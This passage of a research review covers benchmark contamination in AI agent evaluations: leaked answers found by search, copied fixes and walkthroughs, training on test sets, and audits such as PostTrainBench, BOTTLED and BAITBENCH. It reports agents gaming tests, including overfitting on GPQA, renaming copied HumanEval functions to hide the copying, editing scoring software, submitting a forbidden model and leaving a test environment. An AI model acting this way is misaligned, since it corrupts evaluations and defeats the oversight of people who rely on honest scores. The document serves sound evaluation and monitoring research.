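| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24.3% | 72.5 | 87.3 |
| MMLU (medical) | 544 | 7.7% | 92.0 | 94.9 |
| Medbullets | 298 | 3.0% | 73.2 | 76.2 |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 2.7% | 89.0 | 91.3 |
| HLE (biology and chemistry) | 149 | 2.0% | 15.4 | 24.8 |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 0.9% | 28.5 | 40.6 |

Wang and colleagues report that contamination raised scores by up to 4%. That figure comes from HLE and matches the difference between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.83%) and its score on the 77 for which no search returned a suspect address (20.78%). The agent found explicit answers to only three of the 149 questions, which added at most 2.0 points, so leaked answers can't account for the whole difference.

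The rest of the difference comes from questions with a suspect address but no leaked answer. The researchers' list of suspect addresses includes GitHub and any address containing "quiz" or "test", so many ordinary pages match. On MedQA and MedMCQA, scores were higher on the questions without suspect addresses than on the full set, so the same calculation would give a negative inflation.

MedMCQA is a better basis for an estimate because the agent found answers to 507 of its questions. It got about 95% of these right, compared with about 85% of the others. If the two groups were equally difficult, the leaks added about 2.4 points to the overall score. Web search added nearly 15 points in all, so most of the gain would then have come from ordinary research.

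Wang and colleagues also examined what happened within each run. They fitted a Cox model, a method that medical statisticians use for the time until an event. Here the event is the agent's arrival at a correct answer, and the rate at turn *t* is

$$h(t) = h_0(t)\,\exp\big(\beta_1 x_1(t) + \beta_2 x_2(t) + \beta_3 x_3(t)\big),$$

where *h*₀ is the rate without any leakage, and each *x* changes from 0 to 1 once the agent has met one of the three grades. The factor exp(*β*) gives the change in the rate after that kind of leak. For explicit answers it ranged from 2.2 to 8.9 across the six benchmarks. For metadata it was below 1 on five of them, perhaps because agents search longest on questions they find hard.

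Frequent leakage can have little effect on the score. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so it could answer nearly all of those 60 questions without searching.

An agent limited to reputable sources can still find leaked test material. Valyu Deep Research, which draws on curated collections such as the medical database PubMed, found no MedQA answers. But on PubMedQA, a benchmark made from PubMed articles, it found leaked material for 65 of 100 questions by one count in the paper and 78 by another. How much leaks depends on whether the benchmark's questions came from the collection the agent searches.

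### Repaired code and published walkthroughs

CAISI reviewed transcripts and found few successful lookups. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's o3 used a later version of the code in 2 of 498 tasks. In one of them, it wrote that it would download the fix from GitHub for "a lesson".

Cybench, one of CAISI's hacking tests, was a set of 40 puzzles from past competitions. In each puzzle, the agent has to find a secret string called a flag. Competitors often publish walkthroughs afterwards. GPT-5 downloaded one, searched it for the letters that begin a flag and submitted the flag it found. CAISI counted three such solutions by GPT-5 and one by o3.

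Agents looked up answers in 0.3% of transcripts on Cybench and 0.1% on SWE-bench Verified. CAISI calls these lower bounds because its review tool may have missed cases. The newest models in the review date from 2025, and on Cybench only o3 and GPT-5, which CAISI describes as more recent and more capable, succeeded by looking up answers. The low rates are therefore a poor guide to how often current agents do so.

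Liu, Silva and colleagues (2026) report in *DOGBENCH* that lookup was far more common in an early version of their benchmark, DoGBench. The agent receives a software project and a recent change to it, and must make any update that the user documentation needs. Each task comes from a real pull request, a proposed change that people discuss and merge on a public site. The researchers disguised the projects' names, but in 31% of runs the agent still retrieved the original pull request, which could show how people had written the documentation.

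In a further 6% of runs, agents copied directly from other agents' earlier work because they all ran on the same host computer. Blocking the internet would not have prevented this. Liu and colleagues now give each run a fresh container that can connect only to the model provider. They accept that documentation writers normally benefit from the internet, but they found no confirmed copying with this setup.

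### Cursor's comparison

The best-known comparison of scores with and without open access comes from Cursor, a company that sells AI coding tools. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain ran several models on two benchmarks of real bugs, SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, under two conditions. In the standard condition, agents had internet access and the project's history, which in Cursor's older copies of the tasks still contained later changes. In the strict condition, Jain removed the history and blocked every address except a list of package registries.

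| Model | Benchmark | Standard | Strict | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | SWE-bench Pro | 87.1 | 73.0 | 14.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-bench Pro | 74.7 | 54.0 | 20.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | SWE-bench Multilingual | 91.16 | 82.03 | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 79.15 | 71.60 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | SWE-bench Multilingual | 77.80 | 74.40 | 3.4 |
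| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | SWE-bench Multilingual | 76.33 | 76.06 | 0.3 |

The 14% drop reported for Claude Opus 4.8 comes from the first row. It is a drop of 14.1 percentage points, or 16% of the standard score, on one benchmark at the model's highest effort setting. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 ranked above GPT-5.5 with open access but below it without open access.

Cursor has an interest in these results because Composer 2.5 is its own model and Jain recommends benchmarks built from private code, such as the company's CursorBench. However, Composer 2.5 had the largest fall in the study, a result Cursor would not want to invent.

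Jain also had an AI agent review 731 Opus 4.8 transcripts from SWE-bench Pro. The agent classified 57% of them as copying a fix from the public web and 9% as taking one from the project's history. Among successful runs, 63% had retrieved the fix. Jain gives no error rate for the agent.

The 63% and the 14.1-point drop imply that Opus 4.8 could solve most of these tasks without help. Retrieved repairs account for about 55 of its 87.1 points. If its other successes were unaffected, it lost only about a quarter of those 55 points when it had to write the repairs itself.

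In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern while revising the same benchmark. A leading model had copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them.

How often agents look up repairs varies greatly with the conditions, so a rate measured in one evaluator's setup is a poor predictor of the rate in another's. Claude Opus 5 contacted a code-hosting site in only 32 runs on the 642 tasks of the revised benchmark when the network was open. Jain notes that the model tried to look up repairs more often when his instructions told it to keep working without stopping.

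### Why a fall after disconnection is ambiguous

Copied answers may not account for the whole drop in scores in Cursor's comparison. The strict condition also removed material that a programmer would normally use, such as library documentation, discussions of similar errors and the project's earlier history. An agent that used the web only for those could also score lower without them.

Other evaluators have knowingly accepted this loss. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) describes a ban on web access in tests of software repair, although some bug reports contain links and images that the agent then can't open. The evaluators judged that the risk of leaked answers outweighed the value of the missing context.

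Cursor's comparison also combines two sources of answers, because Jain blocked access to the web and the project's history together. The history alone can raise a score considerably, though *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that most of the models tested on SWE-bench Pro gained little from having later changes in the project's history. When the instructions told the agent to inspect that history, Qwen3.6 27B scored 17.13% higher than it did with the later changes removed.

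An agent's score may fall only slightly without web search even if the agent often looked up answers. Gemini Deep Research opened leaked answers to 60% of its questions but lost two points without web search. An evaluator who saw only the two scores would conclude that hardly anything had leaked.

### Designs that separate lookup from research

A third condition can resolve much of this ambiguity. The evaluator runs the same tasks with open access, with only the answer-bearing pages blocked, and with no access at all. The total fall then divides into two parts:

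$$S_{\text{open}} - S_{\text{closed}} = (S_{\text{open}} - S_{\text{filtered}}) + (S_{\text{filtered}} - S_{\text{closed}}).$$

The first bracket estimates the value of looking up answers, and the second estimates the value of everything else on the internet. Both estimates depend on the filter, because points gained from a leaked page that the evaluator misses are counted in the second bracket instead of the first.

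Han and colleagues used a similar design, running the Perplexity agents with full search, with Hugging Face blocked, and with no search. On HLE, search roughly tripled Sonar Deep Research's score, while blocking Hugging Face lowered it only modestly. Most of the benefit of search must therefore have come from other sites, though some of those could also have had copies of the questions.

The researchers looked for such copies by limiting searches to pages published before each benchmark's release. Scores on HLE and SimpleQA were lower than with full search, but still well above those with no search. Newer pages evidently helped, but they include new research as well as copies of the test. Perplexity warned that its date filter misses pages without a recorded date.

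A benchmark that tests search itself can work only if it leaves the web open and blocks just the leaks. BrowseComp, for instance, asks for facts that are hard to find, which makes little sense as a task for an agent without web access. When Anthropic checked Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp results, it found 11 problems that a team of agents had solved in unintended ways. It added the leaks to its blocklist and ran these problems again. The agents solved 8 of them legitimately, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic also reran 11 flagged problems for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 5 remained correct.

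Marking every flagged answer as wrong would have taken less work, and Anthropic did this for three answers from a single agent. But this overcorrects, because the agent might have found the answer another way. For the Opus team, it would have removed 11 correct answers instead of 3.

To find out what the agent retrieved, a reviewer has to read the content in the transcripts as well as the commands. The review in *Sage-A1.5* (2026) looks for evidence that part of the reference solution reached the agent. It doesn't treat a network command alone as leakage, because the agent may only be installing a package or checking its connection.

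Measuring both how often an agent copied and whether it needed what it retrieved requires transcripts and a run with the source blocked. Dan and colleagues identified 351 copied solutions from their transcripts, and their run without GitHub showed that 114 of these depended on copying or on some other use of the site. This number is slightly too high because they counted only tasks that the agent had solved the first time, and an agent sometimes fails a second attempt by chance.

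Counting both the passes that became failures and the failures that became passes gives an idea of how much chance matters. Dan and colleagues cite another revision, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, in which 186 of one model's passes became failures after the leaks were blocked and 15 failures became passes. If only chance were involved, the two numbers would be much closer.

### Traces left by earlier test runs

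Agents can add to the leaked material during a test. *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents?*, a forum post, quotes an Anthropic report on how this happened with BrowseComp. Some shopping sites create a permanent page for every search query, even if they sell nothing that matches, to attract visitors from search engines. An agent that searches such a site using part of a test question leaves its query in a public web address.

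These pages don't normally contain the answer. They can show a later agent how an earlier one broke the question down or which possibilities it considered, and they may reveal that the question belongs to a test. Agents given the same question tend to run similar searches, so a later agent is fairly likely to find these pages. The post argues that the traces will accumulate with each round of testing and may be impossible to remove. It is unknown whether any agent has scored higher because of them.

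Published transcripts can also expose test answers, since a full record of a search agent's run may contain the question, the pages it read and the correct answer. Han and colleagues warn that sharing such records spreads test data beyond its original source, but they released the complete logs of their own experiments so that others could check them. Public transcripts have also helped people detect leaks. According to CAISI, transcripts of SWE-bench runs allowed users to work out afterwards how much agents had benefited from fixes in the projects' histories.

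## Test data in the datasets and models an agent chooses

An agent that builds a model can benefit from leaked test answers without ever seeing them, whereas an agent that answers the test questions itself has to find a leaked answer while working on the question. The model-building agent can download a dataset that happens to include the test questions, train on it, and submit a model that has memorised them. It can also download a checkpoint that somebody else trained on the same material.

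The agent's choice during the test has then caused training-data contamination in the submitted model. Cutting off the internet when the model is scored doesn't help, because the answers are already in its weights. The transcript is also less useful, because it may show only that the agent loaded a dataset of 200,000 examples. A reviewer would have to search that dataset to learn that 50 of them came from the test.

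### How test items reach the submitted model

Most of the known cases come from PostTrainBench, where an AI reviewer checked the code from each run. Rank and colleagues sorted the contaminated runs into four strategies: loading the test set, copying test questions into a script, writing training data to fit the test, and using a dataset someone else had built from test questions. Agents also trained on a mislabelled part of a dataset, and one submitted a model it had not trained.

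#### The test set itself

Loading the test set was the most common strategy. Many benchmarks are public datasets on Hugging Face, so an agent can download one with a line of code. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions and repeated them ten times in its training data. It wrote in a code comment that the purpose was to overfit to GPQA, which means learning those questions rather than the science behind them.

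Blocking Hugging Face would not fully keep test data from the agent, because PostTrainBench gives it a scoring script that needs the test questions to work. Kimi K2.5 directly read the evaluation files for HealthBench, the medical benchmark.

#### A "train" split that holds the test

Publishers usually divide a dataset into splits, including one named "train" for training and one named "test" for scoring. An engineer normally assumes that a "train" split is safe to use, but in the Hugging Face copy of BFCL (the benchmark for calling software functions), the "train" split contains the evaluation data.

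GPT-5.1 Codex Max often failed to notice the test data. Rank and colleagues found that, in 12 ten-hour runs on BFCL, it trained on the evaluation data with three of the four base models. They call this reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing what the score is supposed to reward. But some of these runs may have been honest mistakes, since the data's label was wrong.

The same agent produced PostTrainBench's most striking result, a Gemma-3-4B model that beat Google's version on BFCL. Flagged runs don't keep their scores, so the reviewer presumably passed this one. This agent often trained on BFCL's evaluation data, so the result's credibility depends heavily on whether the reviewer was right to pass it.

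#### Datasets built from other datasets

Many public training datasets are collections of older ones, sometimes reworded. Claude Opus 4.6 trained a model on CodeFeedback-Filtered-Instruction, a dataset of programming exercises that includes problems derived from the HumanEval benchmark. Rank and colleagues consider such derived problems harder to detect than direct copies but just as damaging.

An agent can try to filter such problems out, as Claude Opus 4.5 did in the HumanEval run described earlier. Its filter dropped any example that defined a function with one of about 70 names from HumanEval. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the list probably missed more than half. Even a listed problem would get through if the dataset's makers had renamed the function.

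#### Test questions in "synthetic" data

Agents are allowed to write their own training examples, usually called synthetic data, and some copied the test into them. Claude Opus 4.6 put BFCL questions and their correct answers into a data script, with a comment that marked the prompts as exact copies of test samples 69 and 70. In another run, it added "_custom" to the names of HumanEval functions and left their logic, descriptions and tests unchanged. Rank and colleagues see this as an attempt to hide the copying. The renamed functions would have passed through a filter like the one Opus 4.5 wrote.

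In other runs, agents wrote new examples but used the test to decide what to write. Claude Opus 4.6 looked up by number which BFCL questions its model had failed and wrote training data for those failures. Kimi K2.5 extracted the topics and grading criteria from HealthBench and wrote examples to match.

This is the most debatable of the four strategies. Developers routinely study a model's errors and add training data to correct them, and the reviewer's instructions explicitly allowed agents to look at the test questions. But a model trained to correct its failures on one set of questions will probably improve more on that set than on new questions of the same kind. This problem is more serious the more closely the new training examples follow the test questions.

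#### Checkpoints that have already learned the test

Contamination is harder to detect in a model checkpoint than in a dataset, because a reviewer can't search weights for test questions the way they can search a dataset. Developers also often publish little about their training data.

MLE-bench, which is built from past Kaggle competitions, is particularly exposed to this problem. *CoMind* (Li, Sun et al., 2025) notes that the benchmark's test sets may come from the training data that Kaggle gave to competitors. A competitor who trained a model on all of that data and then published the model broke no rule, but an agent that downloads it for MLE-bench gets a model already trained on some of the test answers.

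Li and colleagues limit the discussions and code their agent can read to those published before the competition's deadline. This rule doesn't keep out contaminated checkpoints, because competitors could have trained them on the full data well before the deadline. So they also restrict the agent's access to public datasets and let it see only other competitors' code. They present this contamination as a possibility and don't measure how many public checkpoints it affects.

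They also entered their agent in eight Kaggle competitions that were still running. This avoids the particular problem with MLE-bench, because Kaggle scored the predictions on its own test data rather than on part of the published training data. The agent ranked above 92.6% of human competitors on average.

Two checkpoints trained on the same test questions may gain different amounts from them. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) started with four small models that had not been trained on two benchmarks of arithmetic and programming. They continued the models' pretraining on 25 billion tokens and put five copies of each test item into the first two billion. Scores jumped, but the gain shrank as training continued on other text. A checkpoint trained on test items early may therefore have a smaller advantage than one trained on them just before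 release.

PostTrainBench gives every agent the same four base models, so if one of these had been trained on a target benchmark's test data, every agent would start with that advantage. A contaminated checkpoint that an agent finds for itself helps only that agent, which distorts the ranking. The agent could benefit without submitting the checkpoint, by using it as a teacher model to generate training examples, which might reproduce test questions.

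#### A finished model instead of a trained one

The audit found one case of an agent using a forbidden model. After several failed attempts to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base, Kimi K2.5 submitted Qwen3-1.7B, the developers' own instruction-tuned version, and admitted this in a note at the top of its script. The substitution required no test data, but the resulting score did not measure the agent's training skill.

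The two names differ by one word, so an agent could also make this substitution by accident. In another run, Claude found that the instruction-tuned model was good at calling functions and considered using it. Claude then reread its instructions and went back to the base model.

### The PostTrainBench audit

Rank and colleagues report 23 contamination flags across five agents, all running on models from early 2026. The table covers the agents they discuss by name. The run counts are based on each agent having either one or three runs for each of the 28 pairings of a base model with a benchmark.

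| Agent | Average score | Runs | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 84 | 12 flags, 8 of them on HumanEval |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.6 | 84 | None |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 17.8 at high effort, 13.8 at medium | 84 at each setting | One "substantive" flag |
| Kimi K2.5 | 10.3 | 28 | On four different benchmarks |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 9.5 | 28 | On GPQA and BFCL |

The word "substantive" suggests that some flags against GPT-5.3 Codex didn't hold up, so the total of 23 may include a few false alarms.

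Claude Opus 4.6's 12 flags amount to 14% of its runs, but they were spread very unevenly. It had 12 runs on HumanEval, three for each base model, and the reviewer never flagged it when the base model was SmolLM3-3B. If each flag belongs to a separate run, the reviewer flagged eight of its nine HumanEval runs with the other three models. The agent may have decided to cheat eight separate times, or it may have repeated one habit, such as choosing the same contaminated dataset. Rank and colleagues suggest that agents may contaminate selectively, depending on how easy a base model seems to train.

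Every agent showed awareness of the rule against training on test data, often by noting it early in a run, and most of the training data came from legitimate alternatives. However, agents sometimes still broke the rule later.

Some violations involved the scoring process rather than test data. In an early trial, OpenAI's Codex agent edited the scoring software to raise its score. Gemini 3 Pro changed a setting in its trained model so that the scoring script would apply a different question format, and mentioned this in its final message.

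Later versions of PostTrainBench don't report any change in how often agents break the rules. The version that Rank and colleagues presented at ICML 2026 reports a best agent score of 27.9%, up from 23.2%, and describes the same kinds of violation. By the end of April, they had added Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 to the benchmark's website, but the list of incidents still covered the older agents, with the same counts. It is therefore unclear whether current agents contaminate their training data more or less often than older ones.

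### Whether more capable agents break the rules more often

The agent with the highest score also had the most flags. Rank and colleagues generalize from this to a correlation between capability and rule violation, and argue that more capable agents are better at finding ways to exploit a test.

The number of flags is weak support for this, because Claude Opus 4.6 had three times as many runs as Kimi K2.5 and so more chances to be caught. Kimi K2.5 broke the rules on four benchmarks, so in at least 4 of its 28 runs, or 14%. The rate for Claude Opus 4.6 was also 14%, though Kimi K2.5 had less than half its score.

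Gemini 3.1 Pro is a more serious problem for the argument. Its score was only 1.6 points below that of Claude Opus 4.6, a gap no larger than the variation between runs, and the reviewer found no contamination in any of its runs. Luck is a poor explanation. If Gemini had violated the rules at the same rate as Opus, and each run were independent, the probability of 84 clean runs would be

$$\left(1 - \tfrac{12}{84}\right)^{84} \approx 0.000002.$$

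This figure overstates the certainty because an agent tends to repeat its habits, so its runs aren't independent. Even so, the evidence strongly suggests that two agents of similar ability behaved very differently. Something other than capability must account for that, perhaps how their developers trained them or the different scaffolds they ran in.

There are too few agents for any pattern in the counts to establish a correlation. The scores are also a flawed measure of capability here, because each flag lowers the average of the agent that broke the rules. More recent evidence doesn't help much either. In *GPT-6 Astra on Codex*, a September 2026 test by the software security company Endor Labs, reviewers confirmed 17 cases of cheating by Fable 5.1, 38 by Opus 5 and none by GPT-6 Astra, but Astra ran in a more restrictive scaffold.

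The argument is stronger if it concerns how agents break the rules. Loading GPQA and labelling the code as overfitting takes no skill. Tracing a model's failures to numbered test samples or renaming copied functions takes more, and Claude Opus 4.6 did both. But Kimi K2.5 showed similar skill when it extracted HealthBench's grading criteria. If skilled agents hide contamination better, reviewers will miss more of it, so counts of flags will understate contamination by the best agents.

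### The BOTTLED audit

BOTTLED makes contamination harder, because its agents get no scoring script and its proxy blocks known copies of the datasets and of models trained on their labels (the correct answers). Sonthalia and colleagues then had GLM 5.3 Flash review every run for sources that the blocklist had missed and give one of three verdicts. The reviewer had access to the correct answers, the agent's files, its full transcript and a log of its web requests.

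| Verdict | When it applies | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | The agent did not use the test labels, or a model trained on them, for its final answers | 59 |
| Contaminated | The agent obtained the labels or such a model and certainly used them for its final answers | 1 |
| Needs review | The agent obtained them, but the reviewer can't tell whether it used them, or the case fits neither verdict | 0 |

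In the contaminated run, the agent also ran on GLM 5.3 Flash, and its task was RAID, the detection of machine-written text. The agent downloaded a detector whose developers had trained it partly on RAID. This information was available to the agent, whose own summary described the detector's training data. The summary also recorded that Hugging Face was blocked and that the agent had used ModelScope, another site that hosts models. Blocking one site gives little protection if another hosts the same checkpoint.

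The run scored 0.857 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Sonthalia and colleagues note that a clean run by Claude Opus 5 scored higher, at 0.925, and think the detector's mixed training data probably limited the contaminated run's score. Clean runs by the same agent are a better guide to how much the detector helped. The two clean GLM 5.3 Flash runs that count towards the results averaged 0.742, well below the contaminated run. One contaminated run isn't enough to tell how much of this difference came from the RAID labels, since a good detector trained on other data might also have helped.

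The researchers extended the blocklist, repeated the run and used the new result. They also repeated 21 runs that had used up their token budgets, this time letting the agent continue past the limit, and the reviewer judged all 21 repeat runs clean.

BOTTLED found one contaminated run in 60, a much lower rate than the 14% for Claude Opus 4.6 in PostTrainBench, but the two rates aren't directly comparable. BOTTLED tested newer models, kept the answers off the agent's machine and blocked the obvious sources. It also defines "clean" more generously, to include runs where the agent tried to get the labels and failed, or got them and certainly didn't use them. The 59 clean verdicts therefore support the scores, but they don't show that the agents never looked for the answers.

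### Whether the agent cheated and whether the score is valid

Suppose an agent has to train a base model to write Python functions, with HumanEval as the target benchmark. It searches for training data and picks a popular instruction dataset with 100,000 programming exercises. The dataset's description doesn't mention HumanEval, but its makers used a language model to reword exercises from many sources, including 40 of HumanEval's 164 problems. The agent filters the dataset for HumanEval's function names, finds nothing, trains on the dataset and submits its model.

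It would be harsh to say that this agent cheated. It followed the instruction as it understood it and took a reasonable precaution. An engineer might easily have made the same mistake. NIST's definition of cheating would still cover the case, because it doesn't depend on what the agent understood. That definition is useful for deciding which scores to trust, but it is little help in judging the agent's honesty.

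The score is invalid as a measure of training skill, however innocent the agent was. Suppose the model solves 30 of the 40 leaked problems and 50 of the other 124. Its official score is 80 out of 164, or 48.8%. On the problems that didn't leak, it scores only 40.3%. With *p* as the share of leaked problems, and *a* as the accuracy on leaked and clean problems, the inflation is

$$p\,(a_{\text{leaked}} - a_{\text{clean}}) = 0.244 \times (0.750 - 0.403) \approx 0.085,$$

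or about 8.5 points. This estimate assumes that the leaked problems are no easier than the rest. They may well be easier, since simple, well-known exercises are probably the ones people copy most. A better check is to remove the 40 exercises, train again with the same settings and compare the two models, though this could take another ten hours of processor time.

How much the inflation matters also depends on which scores are compared. If every agent picked the same popular dataset, the leak would raise all their scores, and their ranking might hardly change. The effect on a comparison with the official instruction-tuned model is less certain, because its developers may have trained on the same dataset or on another with the same flaw. An absolute claim, such as "the agent can produce a model that solves half of all simple programming problems", would be wrong in any case.

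An agent can also behave badly and still earn a valid score, for example if it tries to download the test labels, is blocked, and then builds a legitimate solution. BOTTLED's reviewer would call such a run clean, but an evaluator deciding whether to trust the agent with unsupervised research would want to know about the attempt.

Intent is often hard to establish. In the PostTrainBench run where GPT-5.1 Codex Max misused the OpenAI key, the agent noted after about two and a half hours that it was not allowed to generate training data with it. It switched to public datasets, but several rounds of training produced garbled text. Around the seventh hour, it used the key to generate examples without mentioning the rule again. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the agent's context during the long session.

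If they are right, the agent broke a rule that was no longer in its context. That is more a failure of memory than of honesty, and a scaffold that repeated the rules might have prevented it. The effect on the score is the same either way, because the agent trained its model on examples from a commercial AI system that other agents were not allowed to use.

PostTrainBench's reviewer counts a possible overlap with the test as a violation. A careful evaluator might reasonably exclude such a run, but the flag is evidence that the data is doubtful, not that the agent was dishonest. The comparison between agents mixes the two by including these flags in its tally of cheating.

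## How access limits are enforced and violations scored

An evaluator can tell an agent what it may not use, restrict what its sandbox can reach, or check afterwards what it did. Stricter methods prevent more violations but also block resources the agent could have used legitimately. If a violation still occurs, the evaluator has to decide how to score the run.

### The safeguard each kind of contamination defeats

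*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) sorts contamination by the safeguard that fails to stop it, to help anyone reporting a score work out which problems remain despite the precautions taken.

| Type | What reaches the model | Safeguard it defeats | What works against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test questions or answers, in any wording | None | Keeping the test private |
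| Derivative | The documents from which someone wrote the questions | Keeping the test private | Tracking sources, or writing questions that combine several of them |
| Temporal | The outcome of an event that the question asks the model to predict | Tracking sources, because they are older than the outcome | Asking about events that are still unresolved when the model's training data ends |
| Distributional | Many questions built on the same pattern | Writing new questions after that date | Changing names and numbers, and comparing the scores |
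| Acquired | Answers that the agent obtains during the test | Every safeguard on training data | Isolating the agent, removing answers from its environment and reviewing transcripts |

A private test of clinical genetics can have derivative contamination. If its makers wrote the questions from published case reports, the answers may be in a model's training data even though nobody released the test.

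In acquired contamination, an agent finds the answer already in the sandbox, on the web, or by breaking out of the sandbox. Whether this happens depends on what the particular agent does and what access it has, so a benchmark's makers can't rule it out in advance for everyone who runs the benchmark.

When the agent's task is to build a model, one event can belong to two types. An agent that downloads the test set and trains its model on it has acquired the answers during its run, and the model it submits has direct contamination.

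Angulo and colleagues do not count a written rule as a safeguard, because it works only if the system under test obeys it.

### Rules in the prompt

A written rule takes almost no effort to add and can make distinctions that a network filter can't. PostTrainBench's agents, for instance, may use OpenAI's paid service to score answers but not to write training data. In both cases the agent contacts the same address with the same key, so blocking the address would stop both uses.

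Rank and colleagues put this ban in the scoring script, and it does not appear in the prompt they published. They report that the ban made the forbidden use much less common. But in the run described earlier, GPT-5.1 Codex Max acknowledged the ban and still broke it hours later.

The researchers' explanation, that the ban had dropped out of the agent's context, is plausible but unproven. At its default setting, this agent processed about 964,000 tokens per run on average, while its context holds 400,000, so the scaffold has to condense or discard earlier material during a long run. But an agent that still had the ban in its context and ignored it could have left the same transcript.

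#### BAITBENCH

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents take a shortcut that they can reach but don't need. The agent must predict a value or a label from a table with 50 numeric columns. It can repeatedly check its score on a public test set, where the shortcut works. The researchers then score its solution on a hidden test set, where the shortcut doesn't work.

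There are three tasks:

- In the entity-overlap task, several rows come from the same source, such as one user or device, and each source appears in both the training data and the public test. The value to predict is

$$y = \beta^{\top}x + b_e + \text{noise},$$

where *x* is the row's 50 numbers, *β* a fixed set of weights and *b*ₑ an offset specific to source *e*. An honest model can learn the weights. The offset has no connection with the 50 numbers, but an agent can recover it by averaging the source's values in the training data. The hidden test has only new sources, so this doesn't help there.

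- In the near-duplicate task, every row of the public test has four near-copies in the training data with exactly the same value, so an agent can copy the answer.
- In the no-signal task, the labels are coin flips. An honest agent can't expect more than 50% accuracy, and any real improvement on the public test comes from fitting its particular labels.

Prasad and colleagues planned 180 runs for each of seven agents. In half of the runs, the prompt included a rule that an improvement doesn't count if it appears to depend on leakage, duplicates or overlapping entities.

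On average, two AI judges found that 57.1% of runs exploited the shortcut. The rate was 82.5% for entity overlap, 72.5% for near-duplicates and 16.3% for the random labels. The overall rate was 60.2% without the rule and 54.0% with it. Most of this difference came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose from 51.1% to 59.4%, though this could be chance.

The rule had a clearer effect on what agents wrote. In matched pairs of runs where agents exploited the shortcut both with and without the rule, they called their method invalid or questionable in 9.7% of runs without the rule and 26.5% of runs with it, but still submitted the solution.

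These rates are a poor measure of disobedience. In the runs without the rule, nobody had told the agents to avoid overlapping entities, and looking up a customer's past values is normal practice in many prediction problems. The judges also counted shortcuts that a solution exploited through ordinary optimisation. For example, a standard method that predicts from the most similar training rows would exploit the near-duplicates even if the agent had never detected them. The 54.0% is a better estimate of how often agents fail to follow the rule, but it still includes some unintentional violations.

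A rule may work better when the agent can easily tell whether it is complying. Loading a test set is easy to recognize, but an agent has to investigate to find out that a better score comes from duplicated rows. In a small side experiment, Prasad and colleagues removed four rules from PostTrainBench's prompt, including the ban on training on test data. Agents cheated in 4 of 5 runs without these rules and in none of 4 runs with them. The runs also differed in time limits and base models, so this is only weak evidence.

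CAISI has rewritten its rules to make them easier to follow. In its prompt for exploiting a known software vulnerability, it now allows agents to download and inspect the target's source code, but still forbids them from looking up analyses of the vulnerability or code that exploits it. It also now warns agents that an attempt will fail if they cause the required damage without exploiting that vulnerability.

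### Network limits

A blocklist leaves most of the internet available for legitimate use, but it blocks only the addresses that the evaluator knows about. In BOTTLED, one agent found Hugging Face blocked and got a contaminated model from another site. In machine-learning tasks, blocking a whole site to hide one dataset may also remove thousands of models and datasets that the agent is allowed to use.

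An allowlist blocks copies of the test that evaluators don't know about, unless they are on a permitted site. In its hacking tests, CAISI now lets agents install software packages and visit selected sites. This probably preserves most legitimate internet use, because installing packages was the most common reason for agents to go online in its tests. A good list is much harder to write for a benchmark like PostTrainBench, where an agent might reasonably want any of thousands of datasets.

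A permitted site can also host answers. For example, a package registry may offer a later, fixed version of the software in a task. CAISI avoids this in its coding tests by running them fully offline.

A relay is a server that passes on only approved requests. It can limit a sandbox to a single service, usually the one that runs the agent's own model. If that service includes web search, the evaluator has to switch the search off separately.

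In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) allowed only this one connection. They had Claude Opus 5 build simple prediction models for 36 tasks from published scientific studies. The prompt also ruled out pretrained weights, because a public checkpoint might have been trained on the test data. The agent couldn't retrieve answers from the web. The researchers also tried to withhold the published scores by keeping the score files outside the sandbox, but the task documentation inside it repeated the score for most tasks. In two long attempts, the agent used published scores to estimate how well it was doing on the test.

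If the scaffold runs outside the sandbox, the sandbox needs no internet connection, because only the scaffold has to contact the model. Disconnecting the sandbox stops all retrieval from the internet, but answers may still be in the files on the machine or in the model's memory. Before the test, the evaluator has to install everything the agent may need.

Evaluators can also use tasks whose answers are not on the web. In *DreamBench-SWE* (Singh, 2026), coding agents must remember details from earlier sessions, including randomly generated strings. Singh keeps the hidden tests and reference solutions out of the agents' containers and scans the runs for contamination, but does not claim to isolate the agents from the network. An agent is unlikely to find a newly generated random string online, so internet access is less of a problem here than on a benchmark of published bugs.

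Open access can also harm people outside the test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents left a restricted test environment and gained unauthorised access to another company's systems. The UK's AI Security Institute found that agents took unsanctioned actions in runs with live internet access.

### Reviewing runs with an AI judge

Reviewing transcripts doesn't restrict what the agent can use, but it finds violations only after they happen. Transcripts are often too long for people to read them all, so evaluators increasingly have a language model read them first.

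CAISI first had its judges flag too much, such as every internet search, and then had people check the results. Where the judges' verdicts differed, CAISI looked for unclear rules and rewrote them. The judges became more reliable when CAISI gave them the agent's result on the task (solved or not), the intended solution, and examples of what did and didn't count as cheating. CAISI still combines the verdicts of several judges because any one of them makes occasional mistakes.

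People need to check flagged runs most carefully when violations are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 runs contain a violation. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of honest runs would raise about 100 false alarms, so even if it caught all 10 violations, about nine in ten flags would be wrong.

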